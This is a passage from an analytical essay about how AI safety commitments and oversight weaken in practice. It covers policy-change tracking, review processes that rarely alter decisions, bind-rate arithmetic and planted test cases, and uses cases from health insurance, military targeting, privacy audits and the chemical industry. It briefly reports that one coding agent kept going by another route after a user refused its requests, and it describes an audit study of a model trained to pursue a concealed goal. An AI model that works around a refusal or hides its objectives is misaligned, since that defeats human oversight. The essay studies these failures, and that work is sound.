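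A redline works best for small edits. After a complete rewrite, it marks almost the whole document as new, and readers still have to work out which old promises are missing from the new version. For that kind of revision, the law would need to require a separate list of them. The duty should also cover companion documents, or a developer could move a commitment into one and revise it there with less scrutiny.

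A list of changes would let critics object while a change was still recent and give a regulator specific changes to ask about, but even a perfect list would not stop a developer from weakening its framework. The EU's AI Office may not need to wait for a new rule, because it already receives each update and can compare the texts itself.

### Independent trackers

In the meantime, outsiders do some of this work. The Midas Project, the campaign group behind Gallagher's article, runs a public tracker called Watchtower that logs changes to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones. A tracker like this can alert people much sooner than an academic study can. But the Midas Project has not defined a measure for Watchtower or tested whether different people would classify the same edit the same way, so the log is better for finding individual changes than for comparing companies.

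Independent commentators also find changes that a summary leaves out. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, from version 3.0 of its policy, with no explanation in the new policy. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An earlier comparison, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), reports that version 1.0 covered "containment", including the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company's control, while version 2.0 covered only security.

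This kind of reading requires the old text. Zhu had to get fourteen files from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, and has now published the whole collection with a digital fingerprint for each file so that others can tell if a file is later replaced. The collection should also help auditors, because an auditor who has only the current version will judge the developer against that version, including any loosening that nobody noticed.

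## Reviews and audits that are carried out but change no decisions

A developer can leave its framework's text unchanged, keep its overseer fully staffed, and complete its reviews on time with the right paperwork, yet make the same decisions it would have made without the reviews. To change a decision, a reviewer needs time to examine the case, information to judge it, the authority to refuse, and some reason to use that authority. If any one of these is missing, the review can become a formality.

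### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses to pay it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews for some cheaper tests and procedures. A system called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of treatments that Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

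Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

The doctors had the authority to approve a claim but neither the time nor the information to find a reason to. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared cases. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of these claims were worth. Careful review would therefore have used up much of the saving. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

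Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. About 80% of appeals against refusals of prior authorisation, a different kind of request, succeeded, according to a congressional letter to the company that ProPublica also reported. If both rates applied to the 300,000 denials, Cigna would reverse 12,000 and nobody would look again at 285,000. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80% of the other denials were wrong.

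Decoupling is usually hard for outsiders to measure. In this case they could do it because the company had timed its own reviewers.

### Permission requests from AI agents

AI coding agents run commands, edit files and use outside services on a developer's behalf. Many ask for permission before a potentially risky step, so developers now face a stream of small decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests.

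Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. A plan explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. A permission request more often shows one line of raw code, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out. Even a short command can be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

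That study found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request contained too little information for users to make an informed choice.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving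 agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, at 70% against 43%. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests without close review, but the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits. In addition, 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. A developer who ignores permission requests can still stop an agent that goes wrong, though perhaps not before it deletes a database.

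Review records suggest that reviewers become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's earlier and later reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. The agents' submissions had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits the evidence better than learned trust in good agents, though such trust may have played a part.

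Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, then saw the agent continue by another route. The interviewee could no longer tell whether the agent respected the limit.

### The sign-off before the Minab strike

Armed forces that use AI to select targets usually say that a human makes the final decision. A 2026 attack on an Iranian school is the most prominent test of how much protection this gives, although important facts are still disputed.

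On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was American and used two cruise missiles, and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ somewhat, and the mission's chair had earlier given a figure of more than 168 (UN News, 2026). Associated Press (2026) also found that at least one US missile struck the school. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

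American officials have publicly confirmed that the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as software that combines intelligence, identifies priority targets and helps choose weapons. Nobody has officially confirmed its role at Minab.

The fullest published account comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff trusted these recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars, and specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that do such work by 90%, according to Michigan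 Public (2026).

Other anonymous sources blamed people. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, along with public information about the school. According to Gizmodo, officials quoted by the New York Times thought AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and military systems did not share the data.

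Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Asked about responsibility for such operations, a company executive told the BBC, "That's not our role", according to Dataconomy. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that found that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not have a decisive role in choosing targets.

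These accounts disagree about blame, but most agree that the information about the site was out of date. Albergotti notes that a reviewer who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt the target. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final call, and he may well be right. But that person could have prevented the strike only by checking the record against something else, such as recent satellite photographs or a list of local schools. The civilian-harm specialists might have made that check, but few other people had time to if Bloomberg's sources are right about the speed of the process.

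### Facebook's privacy assessments

Outside auditors have more time than a developer answering permission requests, but their conclusions can have just as little effect. In November 2011 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The final order, issued in 2012, required a comprehensive privacy programme and an independent assessment every two years for twenty years.

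The order required the assessor to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company's size and the sensitivity of its data, explain how they met the order's requirements, and certify that they had worked with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" throughout the period. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as the assessor.

In 2014 an app built by the academic Aleksandr Kogan collected data from about 270,000 people who installed it, and from their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of the transfer from the Guardian in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell the people affected until 2018.

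PwC certified Facebook's controls for the two years to February 2015, during which Kogan's app collected the data. It certified them again for the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook discovered the problem. The published version of the second report is heavily redacted and doesn't show whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

PwC formally examined an assertion by Facebook's management against Facebook-specific criteria that management had set out. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that such assessments were not audits in the usual sense and relied too much on what companies said about themselves.

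The certificates may have been accurate in a narrow sense. Until 2015 Facebook deliberately let apps collect some data about users' friends. An assessor who checked only whether Facebook was operating the controls it had described could honestly approve them, even though the product's design exposed the data of millions of people. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which somebody must be able to observe conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences. PwC could observe some of Facebook's conduct, but only the FTC could impose consequences, and it took no public action over the reports before the scandal broke in March 2018.

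In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a new order. The assessor must now gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove it. The order also created an independent privacy committee on the board, required a privacy review before each new product, and made chief executive Mark Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Rohit Chopra, who argued that the order left Facebook's business model and financial incentives intact.

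The company had an outside assessor under both orders, but only the second required the assessor to test the company's account independently. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the second order, partly because the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in its privacy programme. Meta disputed the accusation and called the FTC's move a political stunt.

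### How courts came to accept compliance structures

The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar weakness in how American courts judged employers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. Many responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures to one another until a respectable employer was expected to have them.

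Edelman and colleagues, in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), studied more than a thousand federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who only mentioned an employer's compliance structure, those who treated it as relevant, and those who deferred to it. Judges who deferred inferred from the structure's presence that the employer had complied, without asking whether the structure worked. Deference became more common over time and was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something a judge could not easily observe.

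Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that organisations help to shape the law that regulates them. Employers respond to a vague law by creating visible structures, such as grievance procedures. As these become normal, judges come to treat them as what the law requires. A grievance procedure can then help an employer in court even if the managers who run it dismiss nearly every complaint. Edelman develops the argument in *Working Law* (2016).

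In 1986 the Supreme Court held in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* that a policy and a grievance procedure did not automatically protect an employer from liability for harassment. In 1998 it gave employers a defence in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. Reasonable care depends on how well a policy works, but Edelman found that lower courts often treated the existence of a policy as enough.

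Many of these structures may have helped employees, and Edelman acknowledged that the same structure could be both symbolic and effective. The study also ends in 1999, and AI law may develop differently. A judge hearing a case under California's SB 53 would at least have to consider whether a developer had complied with its framework, not just published it. But judges will probably find it hard to observe whether a safety team could really have stopped a release, and Edelman found that judges deferred most on this kind of question.

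### Scoring AI companies on their promises

Researchers who assess AI companies from outside also have to rely on visible structures. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their White House commitments using thirty indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. A company got a point if its own publications contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count.

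Two members of Wang's team independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then discussed disagreements. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 combinations, or 76%. Since companies received points for about half the indicators, two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. The first scores therefore involved a good deal of judgement, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the vague wording of the commitments.

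| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The scores also varied widely between commitments. The average was 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, about 53% for sharing information about risks, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 17% for protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for protecting weights, and no company met all three.

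Judging a company by its public disclosures can make it look worse than it is. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the others, including the one on model weights, without publishing anything about them.

A score can also overstate what a company does. Many firms got full credit for marking audio and images as AI-generated because they made no models that produced either. All sixteen got a point for having a forum to share information because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues did not count membership towards the separate point for sharing information about risks, because it wasn't clear that members did so there. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

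Even perfect disclosure would not show what a company would have done without the promise. OpenAI, for instance, tested its models for dangerous abilities before it signed, and might have continued without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether making the commitment changed their conduct.

### The bind rate

The bind rate is a more direct measure of whether a safeguard has an effect. It is the share of occasions on which a safeguard changed the decision it was meant to check:

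b = k / n

Here n is the number of decisions that went through the safeguard, and k is the number it changed. Refusals, delays, added protections and narrower releases all count towards k. For example, Anthropic's policy led it to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Most organisations publish too little to calculate b. The Cigna documents count denials but don't show how often a doctor overruled the algorithm. When an audit has no pass mark, like the one New York requires for hiring software, its result doesn't by itself stop an employer from using the tool. Calculating b also requires judging what would have happened without the review, and a company may credit its safety board with a delay that engineers had already planned.

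A small number of reviews also makes it hard to estimate how often a board refuses releases. Suppose a company's safety board has reviewed 30 releases and refused none. If its true refusal rate is p and the reviews are independent, the chance of no refusals in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 10%, that chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%. For 30 reviews, this limit is 9.5%. A common approximation, the rule of three, puts it at about 3/n.

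| Reviews with no refusals | Exact 95% upper limit on the refusal rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A board that has refused nothing in 30 reviews may never refuse anything, or it may refuse almost one proposal in ten on average. Most AI developers make too few major releases a year to narrow that range quickly, and by the time they have made 100, both the models and the board will probably have changed.

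A low bind rate can also be a sign of success. If engineers know that a board will reject an unsafe release, they may fix the problem before the meeting or never propose the release at all. Ignoring cases where a reviewer wrongly stops a safe proposal, the bind rate is

b = q × d

where q is the share of proposals that are unsafe and d is the chance that the reviewer stops an unsafe one. Two invented boards show how different reviewers can have the same rate:

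| | Unsafe proposals (q) | Chance of stopping one (d) | Bind rate (b) | Unsafe proposals approved, as a share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict board that engineers take seriously | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Board that approves almost everything | 18% | 5% | 0.9% | 17.1% |

Each board changes nine decisions in a thousand, but the strict one lets through one unsafe proposal and the lenient one lets through 171.

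### Planted test cases

An organisation can measure d separately by planting cases that it knows a good reviewer should reject, without telling the reviewer which ones they are. Every planted case is unsafe, so the share the reviewer stops estimates d, and deterrence no longer affects the result. If a reviewer catches all 30 planted cases, the same arithmetic gives a 95% lower limit of about 90% on the catch rate for cases like those.

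Anthropic used this method to find out what its 97% approval rate meant. It paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work with an agent. Once in each session, the organisers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring.

Humans rejected only 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically blocks actions it labels dangerous, stopped 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that a human approved and allowed six that a human rejected.

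Anthropic made the comparison to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and developers might be more careful with a real project. But they would need to be several times more careful to match the classifier. If the result roughly holds for ordinary use, the high approval rate arose partly because people approved unsafe requests, and removing the human reviewer probably made many users safer.

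Airport security also uses planted tests. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Confiscation counts from ordinary passengers could not have shown this failure rate, because nobody knew how many weapons the screeners had missed.

Marks and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with AI audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, as a customer would, and failed. A planted flaw can therefore also show what information an auditor needs.

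A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted case, so the organisation also has to count how many safe proposals the reviewer stops. The cases must be realistic enough that reviewers don't recognise them as planted, and varied enough to cover more than the most obvious dangers. This is fairly easy with permission requests but much harder with a board that decides on a few major releases a year, because its members would probably notice a fictitious model. A company could instead insert a serious but false test result into a real file and see whether anyone asked about it, as long as somebody removed it before the final decision.

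Organisations also have good reasons to keep poor results private. The airport figures came from a leak, and Anthropic published its own figures when it had ready a replacement for the human reviewer.

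## Why some commitments hollow out and others hold

If commitments hollow out for regular reasons, someone who knows how a commitment is set up should be able to predict how it will fail. Mahoney and Thelen's grid predicts this from how strong the defenders' veto is and how much discretion the rule allows.

A developer can revise its safety framework alone, so the grid predicts displacement if the pledge is precise and conversion if it is vague. A statute is hard to amend, so the grid predicts layering if the text is precise and drift if it leaves a lot of discretion.

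### How well the grid fits the AI cases

| Commitment | Veto | Discretion | Prediction | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Weak | Low | Displacement | Displacement | Yes |
| Google's promises to evaluate and report on new models | Weak | High | Conversion | Conversion | Yes |
| US AI Safety Institute's mission | Weak | High | Conversion | Conversion | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Weak | Low | Displacement | Layering, then displacement | Partly |
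| xAI's limit on dishonesty | Weak | Low | Displacement | Conversion, then displacement | Partly |
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards | Weak | Disputed | Conversion, if the text is vague | Conversion or a plain breach | Partly |
| New York's hiring law | Strong | High | Drift | Weak enforcement from the start | Partly |
| OpenAI's promise to minimise risk before release | Weak | High | Conversion | Layering, through a competitor clause | No |
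| White House promise to protect model weights | Weak | High | Conversion | No monitoring from the start | No |
| SB 53's compute threshold | Strong | Low | Layering | Drift | No |
| Privacy board's quorum rule | Strong | Low | Layering | Drift | No |

The record gives the grid only weak support. The grid is clearly right in three of the eleven cases, about as many as someone would get by picking one of the four modes at random, and partly right in four more. Other people might rate some of these commitments differently, and the commitments are not a random sample, since those that fail visibly attract the most attention.

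Anthropic and xAI, the two companies with precise pledges, both eventually replaced them, as the grid predicts, but each took an intermediate step first. Anthropic widened an exception to its pause commitment sixteen months before removing it. xAI argued that its limit did not cover a coding model, then dropped the limit ten months later. These intermediate steps suggest that neither company could freely replace its pledge.

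One explanation is that the companies were not entirely free to change their commitments. Mahoney and Thelen count informal ways of blocking change as vetoes, and criticism from staff or the public may have worked like one for a while. But if we infer the strength of the veto from what the company ended up doing, their grid can explain any outcome. A fair test would require rating each commitment before anyone changes it.

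Mahoney and Thelen also link each mode of change to a type of person who brings it about. They link conversion to opportunists, who don't much mind whether a rule survives and use it however suits them, and drift to "parasitic symbionts", who depend on an institution while undermining it. In a chapter of their book, Ato Onoma describes con men in Kenya who sold fake land documents. The fraud worked only because people trusted land documents, and each fraud made the documents less trustworthy. Politicians let it continue and offered to protect people's property in return for political support.

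A developer that interprets its framework loosely but relies on it to reassure customers and governments is in a similar position. Mahoney and Thelen expect this behaviour where the veto is strong, which it isn't for a company's own policy. But they also say parasites flourish where people expect compliance and nobody can enforce it, which fits most safety frameworks.

### Disagreements about drift

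The poor fit comes partly from a dispute over drift, which Mahoney and Thelen link to high discretion and Hacker's original grid links to precise rules. SB 53's compute threshold supports Hacker. New York's hiring law supports Mahoney and Thelen, because weak enforcement was possible only where the city and employers had discretion.

Older cases are split between Mahoney and Thelen's grid and Hacker's. Glass-Steagall was a vague statute that was hard to amend. Mahoney and Thelen's grid predicts drift for such a statute, while Hacker's predicts conversion, which is what happened. Boeing's certification of its own aircraft fits Mahoney and Thelen's grid better, because Congress kept the requirement to certify each design while rules on delegation accumulated around it. Outdated rules and neglected enforcement also need different remedies, since a legislature can fix an outdated number by amending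 it, but an amendment does little for a rule that nobody enforces.

Such disputes are harder to settle when scholars have no agreed way to tell the modes apart. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, argued that research on drift, conversion and layering lacked clear indicators for distinguishing them, and proposed some.

*Continuity and change in social policy* (Béland and Powell, 2016) restates the political scientist Daniel Béland's more basic objection that terms such as drift, layering and conversion often describe a change without explaining it. Saying that SB 53's threshold drifted means that the number stayed the same while models became more efficient. It doesn't explain why the legislature left itself as the only body that could change it.

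Mahoney and Thelen built their grid partly to answer this kind of question, so its mixed record means much of Béland's objection holds. The labels are still useful for description because they draw attention to whoever could update a rule in a case of drift, and to whoever interprets it in a case of conversion.

Capoccia argues in *When do institutions “bite”?* that theories of gradual change also explain too little about when institutions hold. If people can always reinterpret or work around a rule, it is hard to see how it constrains anyone. Capoccia suggests that those in charge of an institution can resist pressure for change when they control the timing of reform, because they can wait until the public loses interest.

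Capoccia focuses mainly on how incumbents protect an existing rule, but control over timing can also protect a rule that no longer works. A legislature can wait for anger about an AI incident to fade before it considers an outdated threshold. A developer can choose a quiet week to publish a weaker framework. Fixed review dates remove some of that control, though they don't require anyone to act on the review.

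### Competition and the cost of keeping a promise

Insiders mostly blame competition. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky also describes pressure to find that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because the alternative was a damaging slowdown while rivals kept building.

These statements help show how Anthropic's leaders saw their choice, but they come from people defending a decision, and competitive pressure is a more comfortable explanation than a desire for revenue. Still, outsiders had predicted the result. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They thought investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns, even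 at a company founded for safety reasons.

Competition can't be the whole explanation, because similar things happen without it. NASA had no commercial rival racing it to launch the shuttle when Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint six times. But he had a launch schedule to meet, and every waiver avoided a delay.

A more general problem is that it is hard to bind one's future self. A company makes a promise when the trigger is remote and has to keep it when doing so is expensive. Suppose the company considers only its own interests. It will keep the promise if

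C < pS + R

where C is the cost of keeping it, S is the penalty for breaking it, p is the chance of having to pay, and R is the cost of losing people's trust. C tends to grow with the company, but S may not. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was running at nearly $20 billion. If holding back a model cost just 1% of that revenue, each day would cost about $550,000. Two days would cost more than the maximum penalty for one violation, even if the company were certain to pay it.

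For a large developer, then, most of a promise's force comes from R. The developer can reduce R by amending the promise publicly, because a company that explains its reasons probably loses less trust than one caught in a breach. Amending also avoids S, since SB 53 allows a developer to modify its framework if it publishes a justification.

Competition raises C, because customers lost during a delay may not come back. If competition is the main problem, a rule that applies to every developer should hold much better than a company's own pledge. If developers would break costly promises even without rivals, someone other than the developers also needs to judge compliance with the rule and control amendments to it.

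Financial auditing in the United States has both. An independent board, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes common accounting standards that companies follow. Gallagher favours a similar arrangement for AI. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher also cites, sees an advantage in SB 53's lack of detailed standards because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards would be best. An outside board would also need the authority to say no to companies that know much more than it does.

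### Intent, neglect and who gains from inaction

Capoccia points out a tacit assumption in the grid, that powerful people are pursuing a deliberate strategy. Some of the AI cases fit that assumption. President Trump removed three members of the privacy board, and officials told the American testing centre to stop publishing. Others fit it less well. Zhu could not establish whether developers meant to hide the changes their announcements omitted, and California's threshold became outdated while a leading developer was asking for a lower one.

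Galvin and Hacker focus mainly on cases where someone blocks an update on purpose. Blocking is attractive because it is easier than passing a law and harder for the public to trace. But drift can also result from neglect.

Neglect can serve somebody's interests. The politicians in Onoma's account of Kenya benefited from leaving document forgers alone, though they forged nothing themselves. To tell deliberate neglect from accidental neglect, one would want to know who had noticed the problem, who could have fixed it, and whether anyone opposed the repair. A reminder or an automatic update may be enough to fix accidental neglect, but it won't do much to stop someone who wants the rule to fail, since that person can also try to remove the automatic update.

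The gains from a weak safeguard usually go to a few, such as a developer that earns money straight away from an earlier release. The public bears most of the risk of a catastrophe, but no individual has much reason to spend months studying a safety framework. This imbalance helps explain why weak commitments can last, but not why Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for stricter laws. They may expect a common rule to hurt their rivals as much as themselves, or they may be worried about the risk.

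### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers better data on unenforced promises. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

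Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to work continually on reducing waste, for example, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year and reported it to the association. The association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

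*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. It used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. The data included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these members owned about a third of the facilities.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

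E = Σ (e / q)

For each chemical, e is the number of pounds a facility emitted and q is the smallest accidental release, in pounds, that must be reported to the government. The value of q is 1 for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 for relatively mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol. Emitting 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol therefore counts the same as emitting one pound of a highly toxic chemical.

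They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and subtracted this from the facility's actual emissions. A positive result meant the facility was dirtier than its peers. They averaged the results for each firm, giving more weight to larger facilities, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and their relative emissions then improved more slowly. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or facilities. That method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it would have trouble detecting an effect. King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but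 are more confident that it did not speed it up.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the decade. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but the programme's members did not. Anyone who looked only at members' falling emissions could easily have credited the programme for the decline.

The members' poor results may have other explanations. Members may have reported emissions more carefully at the start, or had fewer employees for the same output, which would make them look dirtier for their size. Responsible Care also covered matters that emissions don't measure, such as emergency planning. King and Lenox could explain only a small part of the variation in firms' progress.

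They compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American reactors. The institute had fewer companies to deal with, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a company, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

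Like the nuclear companies, the leading AI developers are few, but they compete much harder and have no equivalent of the commission. They are also harder to study than chemical companies. King and Lenox could check emissions because federal law required facilities to report them, but there is no comparable public record of how well each AI developer's safeguards work.

By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme fulfil its promise. He thinks effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat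 of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. An industry can evidently repair a weak commitment once outsiders have measured its failure, though in this case it took more than a decade.

### The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission

A commitment can also become stronger in practice than its drafters intended. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to enforce its ban on discrimination at work. The act's supporters had accepted weak enforcement in return for the Republican votes they needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. Even the commission's friends called it a "poor enfeebled thing" (Melnick, 2011). It opened in July 1965 with a backlog of nearly 1,000 complaints, just as public attention was moving away from civil rights.

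Those conditions usually produce a hollow commitment. But commission officials had allies in the civil rights movement, and people who suffered discrimination could take their cases to court. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that an employer's rule could be illegal even if it looked neutral, when it disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no real connection to the job. The EEOC had helped develop this theory, which lawyers call disparate impact.

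The commission was much less keen to enforce the ban on sex discrimination. According to *How "Sex" Got Into Title VII*, the commission regarded that provision as a "fluke" and tried to ignore it, although a third of the complaints in its first year were about sex discrimination. This neglect led activists to found the National Organization for Women, which pressed the commission to enforce the law and provided lawyers for women who wanted to sue. Federal courts then struck down state laws that restricted women's work in the name of protecting them.

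*The EEOC's Identity Crisis* (Stemler and Prenkert, 2026) describes how the agency has since abandoned disparate impact after an order from President Trump, and how it dropped existing cases in a way that one court thought unprecedented. But Congress had written disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so workers can still bring such claims themselves. The agency's own practice was easier to reverse than a right that workers could use without the agency.

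SB 53 gives outsiders no similar right, since only California's attorney general can sue under it. A campaign group can publicise an alleged breach, as the Midas Project did, but the case goes no further if the attorney general chooses not to pursue it. Voluntary restraint by a developer is even more fragile. Anthropic's six-week training delay went beyond anything its policy clearly required, but nobody outside the company could have required it to wait longer.

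Commitments also hold better when people who want different things support them. President Roosevelt had workers pay into Social Security partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. In a chapter of Mahoney and Thelen's book, Alan Jacobs writes that progressives and fiscal conservatives both defended this arrangement in the 1950s. Progressives thought that contributing gave workers a strong moral claim to benefits, and conservatives liked the limit on spending. The same contributions later helped protect the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. It is hard to think of an AI safety framework with such varied defenders.

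### How people respond to drift

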